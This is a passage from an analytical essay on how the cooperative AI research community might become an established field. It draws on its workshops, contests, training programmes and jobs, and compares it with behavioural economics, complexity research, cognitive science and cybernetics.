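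The steps can also conflict. A field has to differ enough from its neighbours to give anyone a reason to admit it, but differing too much may offend them, as the founders of cryonics and of nanotechnology did. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory avoided both problems because it contradicted economists in a form they recognised. Hambrick and Chen's account is most useful as a list of questions for a new field: what can it do that others can't, how will its members find one another, and whose standards does it have to meet?

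### Cooperative AI goes to the machine learning conferences

The founders of cooperative AI held their first workshop at a parent discipline's conference. It took place on 12 December 2020 at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference for which Dafoe and colleagues had prepared their agenda. The online programme, *Cooperative AI*, lists five invited speakers, two of them from outside computer science. One, Gillian Hadfield, whose background is in law and economics, spoke about norms. The other, James Fearon, is a political scientist known for explaining why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. One of his explanations is that neither side can commit to keeping the settlement, which is very close to the problem of commitment in the 2020 agenda.

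A second workshop followed in December 2021. Its organisers called the goal of cooperative AI interdisciplinary "by construction" and invited work from fields including cognitive science and social choice, the study of voting and other group decisions. The programme in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021) includes 35 papers, most of them about learning algorithms or robots. A few came from more distant fields, such as one by organisation researchers on whether ambiguous language can help people and machines that use the same words differently. Five of the six keynote speakers were computer scientists. The sixth, Michael Muthukrishna, studies cultural evolution at the London School of Economics. Two workshops are too few to show a trend, but neither gives much evidence that social scientists were joining the field in large numbers.

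Both workshops were "non-archival", meaning the papers did not count as formal publications and their authors could still send them to a journal or a larger conference. This helps a new field attract good work, and it avoids the problem *Complexity* had of competing with better-known journals. The disadvantage is that the finished papers are scattered among other conferences, so a newcomer can't follow the field by reading one publication.

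A workshop that runs one year may also not be accepted the next. NeurIPS (2026) received 454 valid proposals for this December's workshops and accepted 102 of them, about 22%. At that rate, an average proposal would have about a 1% chance of being accepted three years in a row. Well-organised series do much better than average, and the 2026 list includes an eighth workshop on robot learning and a sixth on mathematical reasoning. No workshop on the list has "cooperative AI" in its title.

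Cooperative AI's subject matter is much easier to find at large machine learning conferences than its name. The NeurIPS list includes workshops on networks of agents on the web, language models in social simulations, agents that manage other agents, and the theory of systems of agents. At ICLR, the Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026) include a set of safety tests based on game theory and the paper "AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents". The Cooperative AI Foundation and another organisation also hosted an informal gathering at the conference for people interested in commitment, collusion and oversight, according to ICLR. ICML (2026) lists Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation as a panellist at a July workshop on trustworthy AI.

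The safety workshop Agents in the Wild took place at ICLR in April 2026 and at ICML in July, and a third edition is due at NeurIPS in December. Its organisers told ICML that agents now interact in their own communities with little human oversight, and that coordination among agents is a new source of danger. Scheduling three editions within nine months suggests that the workshop attracts plenty of participants.

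Much of this interest is in a different question from the one the founders asked. In *Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Foundation Models*, a proposal for a 2025 workshop, Hu, Yin and colleagues asked whether adding agents could improve performance as making models larger has. That question is mainly about teams with a common goal. Companies want good teams of agents and will pay for research on them. The harder cases, in which agents work for people who disagree, may get a smaller share of the attention as the subject grows.

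### Contests as meeting points

Some researchers who don't share a theory can compete on the same test. Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, is a collection of simulated worlds for agents that learn by trial and error. In one world, apples grow only if some agents clean a polluted river, and no agent can clean and pick apples at the same time. The testers place newly trained agents with partners they did not train with, including some that clean and others that only eat, and measure the new agents' average reward. An agent that has only memorised how to play with copies of itself will usually do badly.

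The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners turned this into a contest at NeurIPS in 2023, and more than 600 people in over 100 teams took part. A second contest, in 2024, used Concordia, a program in which language-model agents interact in ordinary English. Another model acts as game master and decides what happens. Chandler Smith and colleagues analysed the entries and found that the agents were weakest at persuading others or enforcing a norm. The Cooperative AI Foundation reported on the contest in March 2025, and Google DeepMind released a new version of Concordia that August.

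A contest has some of the advantages of a common model. Entrants from a physics department and a software company get scores on the same scale, and anyone with a computer and some free time can enter without an invitation. But an economist with a theory of bargaining would still have to turn it into a working program, so contests attract programmers more than social scientists.

Rankings can also encourage agents to harm each other, even at a loss to themselves. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one spends 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's. It now leads 9 to 7, although it has fewer points than before. In July 2026 the foundation published a post about designing cooperative AI competitions "without spiteful incentives". Organisers can reduce the problem by basing prizes on each agent's own average score with many partners it isn't competing against, which is how the Melting Pot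 measure works within each test. But if entrants meet only the organisers' agents, the contest can't show how entrants would treat one another.

### An older community with the same subject

Computer scientists had been holding meetings about cooperating agents for forty years before the first cooperative AI workshop. In 1980 a small group met near Boston for a workshop on distributed artificial intelligence, which studied how several programs could solve a problem too large for one. A typical idea from that year was Reid Smith's contract net. One program announces a task, others reply with bids describing how well they could do it, and the first program awards the contract to the best bidder. AI agents now hand parts of a job to other agents in a similar way.

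The early programs all shared a goal. In "Deals Among Rational Agents" (1985), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth dropped that assumption and asked what bargains agents would reach if each served its own interests. This is recognisably the central problem of cooperative AI, and Rosenschein was on the panel at the 2020 workshop.

By the late 1990s the community had three separate meetings. They merged into the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), which first met in Bologna in 2002 and has met every year since. Its 25th edition took place in Cyprus in May 2026. IFAAMAS's *Welcome Message from the Chairs* (2026) reports that referees reviewed 1,359 papers for the main programme and accepted 338 as full papers. The community also has its own journal, prizes and foundation, so it has most of the institutions that cooperative AI lacks.

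The numbers of submissions in some of the conference's subject areas show where its members' interests lie.

| Area | Submissions | Accepted as full papers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and adaptation | 385 | 18% |
| Game theory and economics | 285 | 24% |
| Generative and agentic AI (new in 2026) | 191 | 18% |
| Simulation of societies | 77 | 26% |
| Coordination, institutions, norms and ethics | 53 | 25% |

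The area on generative and agentic AI, which covers agents built on language models, was already the third largest in its first year. Papers on institutions and norms, the most relevant to political scientists and lawyers, were one of the smallest groups, but the topic has a long history. AAMAS's *Workshops* (2026) describes a series on norms and institutions that has produced 17 volumes of papers, and another workshop on when a machine should disobey its instructions. None of the conference's 17 workshops in 2026 had "cooperative AI" in its name either. One workshop's programme, *Best Paper Award and Lightning Talks*, includes a paper on language-model agents that learn to choose cooperative partners in social dilemmas, so this newer kind of research is already appearing at AAMAS.

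The two communities share some people. Kate Larson, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda, helped run a section of the 2026 AAMAS programme. Chris Amato and Fei Fang, who were panellists at the 2021 cooperative AI workshop, also had organising roles at that conference, and Michael Wooldridge, a panellist in 2020, gave a keynote. Established multi-agent researchers probably don't regard cooperative AI as a rival or a fad, since these four took part in both communities.

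People can move between research communities more easily than vocabulary does. Peter Stone spoke at the 2020 workshop about "ad hoc teamwork", in which an agent has to work with partners it did not train with. The organisers of the 2021 workshop invited papers on "zero-shot coordination", which they described in almost the same way. The problems differ slightly, because researchers on zero-shot coordination often assume that the partners learned separately but by the same method, while researchers on ad hoc teamwork usually allow any kind of partner. Still, a student who searches for one term could easily miss years of work under the other.

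Some multi-agent researchers think this is happening on a large scale. Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues reviewed more than 1,400 papers for *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, which they presented at NeurIPS in 2025. According to Paper Notes' *Multi-Agent*, they argue that new systems of language-model agents depart from established theory in several ways. For example, the models have no built-in social behaviour, and designers neglect what earlier researchers learned about agents that act at different times and need a standard way to communicate. The researchers are partly defending their own specialty, and departing from old theory is a mistake only if the theory still applies. Agents that can talk in English may not need the formal languages researchers designed in the 1990s, but they still need a way to avoid acting on outdated messages.

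Cooperative AI's founders had a good reason to choose NeurIPS over AAMAS. The people building the most capable models go to machine learning conferences, so arguments about how to build those models have the most effect there. In Hambrick and Chen's terms, the founders sought legitimacy from the group with the most power over the technology. But machine learning researchers can't give them standing in economics or law. The AAMAS community also already knew a good deal about the questions cooperative AI wanted to answer.

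### AI safety, machine learning and AI ethics

Cooperative AI researchers also have to deal with the divisions inside AI safety. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community with roots in the study of threats to human survival and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities supported one another because the same networks recruited people, shaped their view of the risks and rewarded their work.

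A researcher who posts on a forum can get expert comments within a day, while a journal's referees may take months. But outsiders seldom read the forums, and those who do may see like-minded readers approving the work. Ahmed and colleagues were concerned that moral conviction and claims to knowledge had become hard to separate in this community. The same could be said of many movements, including early environmental science. This difficulty suggests that safety researchers should value criticism from people outside their networks, though it doesn't show that their claims are wrong.

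One group of likely critics works on AI ethics, which covers problems such as discrimination by automated systems and who should answer for the harm they do. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two complaints that keep ethics and safety researchers apart. Many ethics researchers believe that talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention away from people AI systems already harm. Engineers often find calls for justice or inclusion too general to tell them what to change in a model.

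Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the gap between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. 9.5% of the papers were mixed. They classified authors by the same method, using all of each author's papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 who had written at least two. They report that 83.1% of the network's links joined authors of the same kind.

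That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an author's label depends partly on the author's collaborations. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, any safety keyword it matches makes the ethics author mixed, and any ethics keyword makes the safety author mixed. These definitions therefore rule out any link between the two pure groups. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among the authors and by rewiring the links at random, but neither check removes this problem. The share of mixed authors in the network is also striking, at 51%, though a single stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed.

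The shortage of mixed papers is better evidence of a divide, and so is the fact that about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. If a few of their authors changed jobs or lost interest, much of the contact would disappear. The collection includes 2,874 pure safety papers, so safety researchers have won regular space at the main machine learning conferences. They are still a small minority there, with under 3% of everything the 12 conferences published. The study left out AAMAS, forums and preprints, so it misses much of the work on interacting agents and much of the safety community's own discussion.

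Cooperative AI researchers could be useful go-betweens. When pricing programs learn to keep prices high, customers lose money now, which answers the complaint about speculative risks. Engineers can also measure the overcharge, which answers the complaint about vagueness. How two agents should divide a gain is also a question about fairness. But such papers would have to be presented at conferences that ethics researchers attend, and the workshops since 2020 have mostly been at conferences for people who build models.

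### Where the work will be published

Cooperative AI has workshops, seminars and contests, but no journal that carries its name. Its researchers could start one, but the history of *Complexity* suggests they would struggle to fill it with good papers unless hiring committees in computer science or economics gave authors credit for them. *Topics in Cognitive Science* suggests a better model, in which editors choose a subject, such as commitment between agents, and ask a lawyer, an economist and a computer scientist to write about it together. A special issue of an established economics or political science journal could do the same, and the authors' colleagues would already know the journal.

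If nothing of this kind exists by the end of 2028, most of the field's reviewed papers will probably appear at the three large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. AAMAS should come some way behind, because young researchers who study language models gain more from publishing at the larger conferences. Fewer than one in ten of the papers will appear in journals of economics, political science, law or psychology. To test this, one could take all reviewed papers from 2029 that cite the 2020 agenda or the 2025 report on multi-agent risks, exclude non-archival workshop papers, and count the rest by venue. The prediction would be wrong if AAMAS and its journal published more of these papers than the three machine learning conferences combined, or if social science and law journals published at least one in ten.

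## Training and jobs

A field lasts only if newcomers replace the people who retire or leave. Once its numbers settle down, its size depends on how many people join and how long they stay:

researchers in the field = newcomers per year × average years in the field

If 15 people join each year and stay for 30 years, the field levels off at 450 researchers. If 50 join each year but stay for only three, it levels off at 150. Summer schools and fellowships mostly raise the number who join, while jobs determine how long they can stay.

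### Behavioural economics: a workshop for economists

Kahneman had the idea for the summer workshop that trained many of the second generation of behavioural economists. The Russell Sage Foundation started it in 1994 as a two-week course, held every other year, for about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty. The 2026 workshop was the sixteenth, so roughly 480 people have attended, or about 15 a year.

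Former students of the Russell Sage Foundation's summer institute include David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both became professors at Harvard, and Terrance Odean, who became one at Berkeley. Laibson has led the workshop with the economist Matthew Rabin since 2004, and Mullainathan came back to teach in 2010, 2012 and 2014. According to the foundation's *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute*, most leaders in behavioral economics once attended as students.

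The foundation has an interest in that claim, and even if it is true, the workshop may not be solely responsible. The organisers ask referees how an applicant ranks in their doctoral class, so they choose people who would probably have done well anyway. The workshop did at least introduce these people to one another and to the field's founders early in their careers. It was also cheap, at about $6,700 a student under the 2026 grant of $199,998.

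The Russell Sage Foundation's *Summer Institute in Behavioral Economics* (2026) is for graduate students and new faculty in economics. People from psychology, business or public policy can apply only if they have advanced training in economics. These rules follow the same logic as Kahneman's advice to support economists who were willing to be influenced.

The timetable also suited people who would soon be looking for jobs in economics. The Russell Sage Foundation workshop's organisers have kept programmes from 2008 onwards, which include sessions on behavioural labour economics, corporate finance, household finance and development economics. Economics departments already advertised posts in labour, finance and development. A graduate could apply for one of these, teach the standard course and do behavioural research, so no university had to create a post in behavioural economics first. From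 2010 to 2022, every programme had a session near the end called "Going Forth and Doing Research".

A former student who got a post in an economics department could train others. If 10 of the 30 people at one workshop became professors and each supervised one doctoral student every two years, they would train 150 economists over 30 years. With doctorates in economics, those students could apply for the same kind of job.

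### Complexity research: a thousand students and few posts

The Santa Fe Institute's summer schools began in 1988, and more than a thousand students had attended by 2010, according to Li Vigni. That is an average of at least 43 a year, nearly three times as many as the Russell Sage workshop.

The schools taught a standard set of tools, including network theory, statistical physics and agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who each follow simple rules. They also gave students a common list of subjects to apply these tools to, such as financial markets, immune systems and cities. Li Vigni met former students in many of the European and American laboratories he visited. The schools helped make the institute's methods an international standard, and in the early 2000s the institute set out to spread them further abroad.

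Former students who went back to a physics or biology department could use the new tools there, but those who spent longer at a complexity institute took a bigger risk. Li Vigni writes that such institutes can temporarily shelter unconventional researchers, who may then have trouble finding a permanent job elsewhere. For example, someone who has used physics to model social behaviour may have to convince a physics department that the work contains enough physics. A computer scientist in Paris described complexity as a place to "have fun" outside a discipline, and thought people who wanted promotion had to stay inside one.

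Li Vigni does not say how many former students found permanent posts, so the problem could be common or rare. But the institutes could not have employed many of them, since most had few resident researchers. The institutes were more useful to people who already had secure jobs. Ricard Solé, for instance, has been an external professor at Santa Fe since 1997 and founded a complexity laboratory in Barcelona.

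Li Vigni asked doctoral students and postdocs why they had come to a complexity institute. They named a particular method, a specialty or a researcher they wanted to work with, and none mentioned complexity itself. Such people can easily leave the field without changing what they do, because they can use the method anywhere.

### Cognitive science: degrees without many departments

Cognitive scientists created more degrees than complexity researchers did. Vassar College began offering an undergraduate degree in cognitive science in 1982, and dozens of American colleges had programmes by the early 1990s.

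The degrees did not lead to many academic posts in cognitive science. Few universities had a cognitive science department that could hire the graduates, and Núñez and colleagues found that those departments mostly appointed people trained in older disciplines. At first they had no choice, because hardly anyone had a doctorate in cognitive science. But they were still hiring this way in 2019, more than thirty years after the University of California, San Diego decided to create the first such department. New PhDs in cognitive science therefore had to compete for many of their jobs with psychologists trained only in psychology.

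Undergraduates had less reason to worry, because employers outside universities seldom care which department awarded a degree. Stanford's programme in Symbolic Systems combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. Its graduates include Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, and Marissa Mayer, an early Google engineer who later ran Yahoo. They may not be typical graduates, but their mixed education did not prevent them from succeeding in the technology industry. Such an education can also lead to research. One of the foundation's 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows studied Symbolic Systems, took a master's in computer science and is now a doctoral student in cognitive science at Berkeley.

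### Publishing and hiring

The histories suggest that crossing disciplines can harm a career, and several studies have tried to measure the effect. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) summarises one of them, in which Leahey and colleagues studied 854 scientists at 52 American research centres with ties to industry, and their roughly 32,000 articles. They scored each article from 0 to 1 by the variety of disciplines in its references, using a measure similar to Rao–Stirling diversity, and averaged the scores for each scientist.

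A scientist with a score 0.1 higher published about 7% fewer articles over a career, but each article received about 7% more citations. Someone who would otherwise have published 40 articles with 20 citations each would have about 37 articles with a little over 21 each, so the total number of citations would hardly change. But a young researcher applying for a first job has had little time to collect citations, so a hiring committee may notice only the shorter list of articles.

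Scientists who choose interdisciplinary work may differ from others in ways that affect how much they publish. Leahey and colleagues therefore also compared each scientist's more interdisciplinary years with the same person's other years. In this comparison, an increase of 0.1 in interdisciplinarity was associated with only about 1.4% fewer articles that year. This suggests that differences between people explain part of the larger gap, although a project may also take more than a year to affect output.

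Leahey concluded that most of the delay came from planning and doing the research, because collaborators had to learn unfamiliar ideas and ways of speaking. If so, training could reduce the delay more than making journals more open to interdisciplinary work would. A student who has learned some game theory and law should need less time to start a project with a lawyer.

*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a more direct penalty in hiring. The researchers followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and became faculty at 355 American universities. They measured the Rao–Stirling diversity of the papers each person published around the time of the doctorate, and accounted for the person's university, number of papers, citations and supervisor.

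In four broad fields, an increase of 0.1 in diversity went with lower odds of a post at a university in the top 5%.

| Field | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Life and earth sciences | −13.1% |
| Biology and health | −12.4% |
| Physics and engineering | −11.2% |
| Social sciences | −10.5% |

For a physicist with a 10% chance of such a post, an extra 0.1 would reduce the chance to about 9%, and an extra 0.3 to about 7%. The penalty shrank when Zheng and colleagues used a broader definition of a top university. It mostly affected people who applied in the field of their doctorate, rather than those who moved to a different field.

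A modest disadvantage at a few universities matters because those universities train so many professors. In the same data, the top 10% of universities had trained 40% of the new faculty but hired only 13% of them. Specialists in those departments therefore have an unusually large influence on what future professors learn.

The penalty may arise partly because departments hire people who resemble their existing members. New faculty with less interdisciplinary doctorates had reference lists more like those of their new colleagues. This preference could be prejudice, or departments could reasonably want people who can teach their courses and supervise their students.

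Zheng and colleagues suggest that top universities are losing good researchers, because the more interdisciplinary people they did hire went on to publish more. In biology and health at top universities, an extra 0.1 of diversity was associated with 0.74 more publications ten years after the doctorate, compared with 0.28 elsewhere. But the study includes only people who got faculty jobs. If committees demand more from interdisciplinary candidates, the ones they hire will be unusually good, and the rejected candidates might not have done as well.

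People who never get a post are harder to study. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of young researchers in astrobiology, which combines biology, geology, chemistry and planetary science to study life in the universe. Of those who answered, 93.6% were worried about their careers in science. More than half of the doctoral students, postdocs and junior scientists either did not plan to stay in academia or were unsure. But only 142 people took part, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. The American government had also been delaying and cancelling grants, so chemists surveyed that winter might have given similar answers.

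Dzurilla and colleagues also describe a much larger 2024 study by Berkes and colleagues, which covered 154,000 people who earned doctorates between 1970 and 2013. Those who did the most interdisciplinary work stopped publishing much earlier in their careers. Some may have moved to good jobs in industry, but a field that depends on published research would still have lost them.

Mathematics and computing are a partial exception. Zheng and colleagues found no overall penalty in these fields, but they did find one for graduates of the highest-ranked universities. This matters for cooperative AI because most of its newcomers are computer scientists and many study at leading universities.

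### How people enter cooperative AI

The Cooperative AI Foundation runs several programmes for newcomers, and its PhD fellowship is the most selective for doctoral students. The foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) lists 16 fellows chosen from 177 applications (9%), and its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places (6%).

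Fellows receive money for conferences and computing, and invitations to the foundation's events. The highest-ranked fellows also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. Somebody else pays for most fellows' doctorates, and the foundation adds to that training, much as Russell Sage added two weeks to an economist's training.

At least 14 of the 30 fellows were studying at Berkeley, Oxford or Carnegie Mellon when the Cooperative AI Foundation announced their awards. The foundation also paid to set up Carnegie Mellon's laboratory for the foundations of cooperative AI, which is led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Two of the 2025 fellows belonged to it. A laboratory like this can give a student a supervisor and colleagues for several years, which a summer school cannot do.

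Few fellows come from the social sciences. Almost all of those who named their doctoral subject were in computer science or machine learning, and the exceptions included one in statistics and one in cognitive science. Some had studied economics earlier, but none described themselves as a doctoral student in economics, law or political science. The Cooperative AI Foundation's managing director wrote in *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) that the field needs more computer scientists who know game theory, but also researchers from complex systems and the social sciences.

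The summer school is easier to enter. It had more than 65 participants in England in 2025 and 45 in Toronto in August 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes five days of talks, posters and group projects. One speaker, Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University, asked how AI systems might learn from legal methods and whether powerful systems would obey the law. The team that won the prize for best project asked whether changing what two bargaining agents know could make both better off.

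Tilli (2025) reported in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that 74% of participants in the 2024 school felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field. This enthusiasm is only a first step towards such a career, and some participants will have applied because they were already planning one.

The foundation also supported a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town, which ended in April 2026. The fellowship accepted 10 people, about 1% of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The foundation also pays for a few places on two outside programmes that match newcomers with mentors in AI safety. A fellow on one of these programmes studied whether populations of language-model agents develop lasting norms of cooperation.

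Established researchers have a separate retreat. The 2024 event in California drew people from companies, universities and nonprofits, and most said it had led to new collaborations. A retreat can help students indirectly by giving their supervisors new ideas and contacts, but it does not add people to the field.

### How many people join each year

In 2026 the summer school had 45 places, the PhD fellowship had 14 and the Cape Town fellowship had 10, for a total of 69. Some people held more than one place. The foundation named eight participants in its account of the summer school. Two were PhD fellows from 2026, two were PhD fellows from 2025 and two had been fellows in Cape Town.

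If nobody else attended more than one programme, the programmes trained 65 different people, 63 of them new that year. If all the 2026 fellows also went to the summer school, only 43 were new. The outside programmes add a few more, so a reasonable estimate is 45 to 65 newcomers a year. That is three to four times the output of the Russell Sage workshop.

| Programme | Years | People per year |
|---|---|---|
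| Russell Sage workshop | 1994–2026 | about 15 |
| Santa Fe summer schools | 1988–2010 | at least 43 |
| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship | 2025–2026 | 15 |
| Cooperative AI summer school | 2025–2026 | about 55 |
| Cape Town fellowship | 2026 | 10 |

The estimate leaves out the foundation's eight-week online course, which takes 36 to 44 hours in total and has attracted a journalist and a software engineer as well as academics. It also leaves out doctoral students who work on interacting agents but have not joined any of these programmes, just as the Russell Sage figure leaves out behavioural economists who never went to the workshop. The comparison therefore covers only training programmes, not whole fields.

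The PhD fellowship is the closest equivalent to the Russell Sage workshop, because both mainly support doctoral students. Each takes about 15 people a year. In total numbers, cooperative AI looks more like complexity research, which trained plenty of people but had few permanent posts for them. An intake of 55 people a year would support a field of 550 if they stayed for ten years, but only 110 if they stayed for two.

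### Jobs in companies and government

Some of the world's richest companies employ people to study AI agents, so a newcomer to cooperative AI can make a living in the subject without a university post. Complexity research lacked this advantage. These companies usually pay far more than universities do and have the computing power to test large groups of agents. Their staff can also study models that outsiders have not seen yet.

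Company researchers also help to train newcomers. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind was a mentor in Cape Town, and his colleague Marc Lanctot spoke at the 2026 summer school. But six of the eight mentors the foundation named in Cape Town worked at universities or academic institutes. If companies hired those six, the field might produce better experiments for a few years but fewer new researchers afterwards. Economics departments that hired behavioural economists in the 1990s faced less risk of losing them, because no industry was trying to hire so many of them at such high salaries.

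Secrecy is another risk. A company may not want to publish a weakness in agents that it sells. Students elsewhere then can't build on the result, and the researcher who found it has less to show when applying for university jobs. AI companies do publish some of this work, including Melting Pot and Concordia, which both came from DeepMind, so the risk is greatest for findings that would embarrass a company or help its competitors.

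Companies can also change their priorities much faster than universities. A manager can move a whole team to a new product in a week, while a tenured professor can keep working on an unfashionable subject for decades. People in companies also choose to move between very different subjects. Thore Graepel, an author of both founding papers, left DeepMind for Altos Labs, which studies how to rejuvenate cells. He has since returned to lead a team working on the future after artificial general intelligence, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*. His career shows that people who leave can come back, but that even a founder may not keep working in the field.

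Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute offer a third kind of job. Their researchers can compare models from competing companies and have no product to protect. They may still have to keep dangerous findings secret, and a new government could cut their budget or give them other work.

On balance, industry jobs probably help the field while it is small, because many graduates would otherwise leave the subject. They would become a problem if companies hired most of the supervisors, or if the companies that make agents kept the best evidence about them private.

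### What should become of the first 30 fellows

Most of the 30 fellows from 2025 and 2026 should have finished their doctorates by the end of 2031. Unless departments of economics, law, political science and psychology start advertising posts that suit them, no more than three fellows will be working in those departments by then. The rest will mostly be in companies or in departments of computer science and closely related subjects. More than half of those at universities, but fewer than half of those in companies, will have published something in the previous two years about agents that serve different people.

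Anyone could check this from the fellows' public profiles and publication lists. Four or more fellows in social science or law departments would count against the first part and suggest that the field can place graduates outside computing. The second part would fail if the company researchers published on the subject as often as the academics. With only 30 people, a small difference could be due to chance, so including later fellows would make the test better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* accepts applications until 20 December 2026.

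## How far past cases can predict

Cognitive science, behavioural economics and complexity research are familiar examples partly because they lasted. Other groups of researchers chose a name, held a workshop and won a grant, then went back to their own departments, and hardly anyone writes their history. The features these well-known fields share may therefore be common to most new fields, including the ones that failed.

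### The fields nobody remembers

Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers tried to start 40 interdisciplinary fields, and that 30 of these had a founding grant.

| | Lasted | Dissolved | Total | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding grant** | 5 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| **No grant** | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| **All fields** | 6 | 34 | 40 | 15% |

Of the six fields that survived, 83% had a grant, but so did 74% of those that dissolved. A historian who studied only the survivors might therefore overestimate how much a new field needs a grant. At most, a grant raised a field's chance of lasting from 10% to 17%. Even that difference is fragile, because if one more unfunded field had lasted, the rate without a grant would have been 20%, and grants would seem to do harm.

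Three surviving fields are weaker evidence than six. If three-quarters of new fields get grants and the grants make no difference, three survivors chosen at random will all have received grants 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Private money supported all three of the older fields in their early years, but that would be unsurprising even if the money had made no difference.

Comparing the three fields with one another avoids part of this problem, because their outcomes differed. However, selection can distort these comparisons too. In another invented example, 25 new fields have only a precise shared problem, 25 have only plenty of money, 25 have both, and 25 have neither. The fields with neither disappear, and the other 75 last. Among the survivors, every field without a precise problem has plenty of money, but only half of those with a precise problem do. Someone who saw only the survivors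 might think that money makes a field's problem less precise, although money and precision were unrelated at the start.

Behavioural economists had the most precise question and cost their funders the least, while the Santa Fe Institute had a very broad topic and a larger budget. Some of this contrast could arise because fields with neither money nor a precise question disappeared, and so are missing from the comparison. The contrast also has other causes, such as who paid the researchers' salaries.

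The best remedy would be to list new fields before anyone knows what will become of them, then return to them decades later. A quicker check is to look for fields that had the same advantages as the survivors but fared differently.

### Cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had nearly every early advantage. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for a series of conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953, whose participants included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. The participants shared a vocabulary based on feedback. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off to correct it. A person reaching for a glass watches the hand and corrects its path, and a family might calm a quarrel in a roughly similar way. Wiener's book *Cybernetics*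 (1948) gave the conferences their name and made the subject famous.

Someone applying Frickel and Gross's propositions in 1953 would probably have predicted that cybernetics would succeed. But Wiener and von Neumann had by then stopped attending the Macy conferences, and that year's conference was the last. Mead recalled in 1968 that the participants had expected to do real interdisciplinary research in their new language, but "instead, the whole thing fragmented."

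Umpleby (2008) suggests in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* that cybernetics may never have formed a coherent movement. Its participants stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals. A few universities started cybernetics programmes, but these usually closed when their founders retired or died. The Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, the leading American centre in the 1960s, closed in the 1970s, around the time its founder, Heinz von Foerster, retired.

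Umpleby also thinks the American Society for Cybernetics started rather late, in 1964, when some American officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting ahead in the subject. The delay can't explain much by itself, because the society started only 11 years after the last Macy conference, while cognitive scientists waited 23 years between their 1956 symposium and their society's first meeting.

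The two societies differed more in what they did next. In the early 1970s the cybernetics society lost a dispute with the publisher of its journal, and the journal carried on without it. The journal printed mostly engineering papers, while cybernetics was moving towards biology and the social sciences. The society held no meetings in the late 1970s. In 1987 its members decided to concentrate almost entirely on "second-order" cybernetics, which treats the observer as part of the system, and membership fell to about 100. The Cognitive Science Society kept its journal and its conference, and psychology, a very large discipline, supplied it with members when others left.

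The ideas of cybernetics did better than its institutions. Engineers use feedback to control machines, and computer scientists and family therapists took up other parts of the subject. Umpleby, a former president of the society, complains that complexity researchers at Santa Fe rarely refer to this earlier work and have reinvented some of its main ideas. His complaint is partisan, but it shows how earlier work can be forgotten when no department teaches a field's history.

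Cooperative AI has a committed funder, prominent founders and a common vocabulary. Cybernetics had all three in 1953 and later declined, so they are weak evidence that cooperative AI will last.

### Cases chosen by a funder

Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) covers a wider range of cases. He worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted to help the small field studying risks from advanced AI grow. His announcement, *New Report on Early Field Growth* (2017), lists eight cases, including political and social movements as well as academic fields.

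Muehlhauser mostly chose cases that had useful sources and seemed similar to AI risk research as he saw it in mid-2016. Their similarity makes them more relevant to cooperative AI than a random sample would be. But choosing cases with useful sources reintroduces selection bias, because people write more histories of fields that became important. He did include two fields that had grown very little, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

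Muehlhauser mainly concluded that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that "those methods often work". In academic research, these include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. This is encouraging for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has used several of them. But Muehlhauser did not count how often the methods failed, so "often" could mean a third of the time or three-quarters of it. In the invented example above, a funder who had backed the five survivors could also truthfully say that grants often work.

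He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases more quickly, aiming to spend less than ten hours on the history of the conservative legal movement. He warned that his impressions of these other cases were more likely to be mistaken.

#### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

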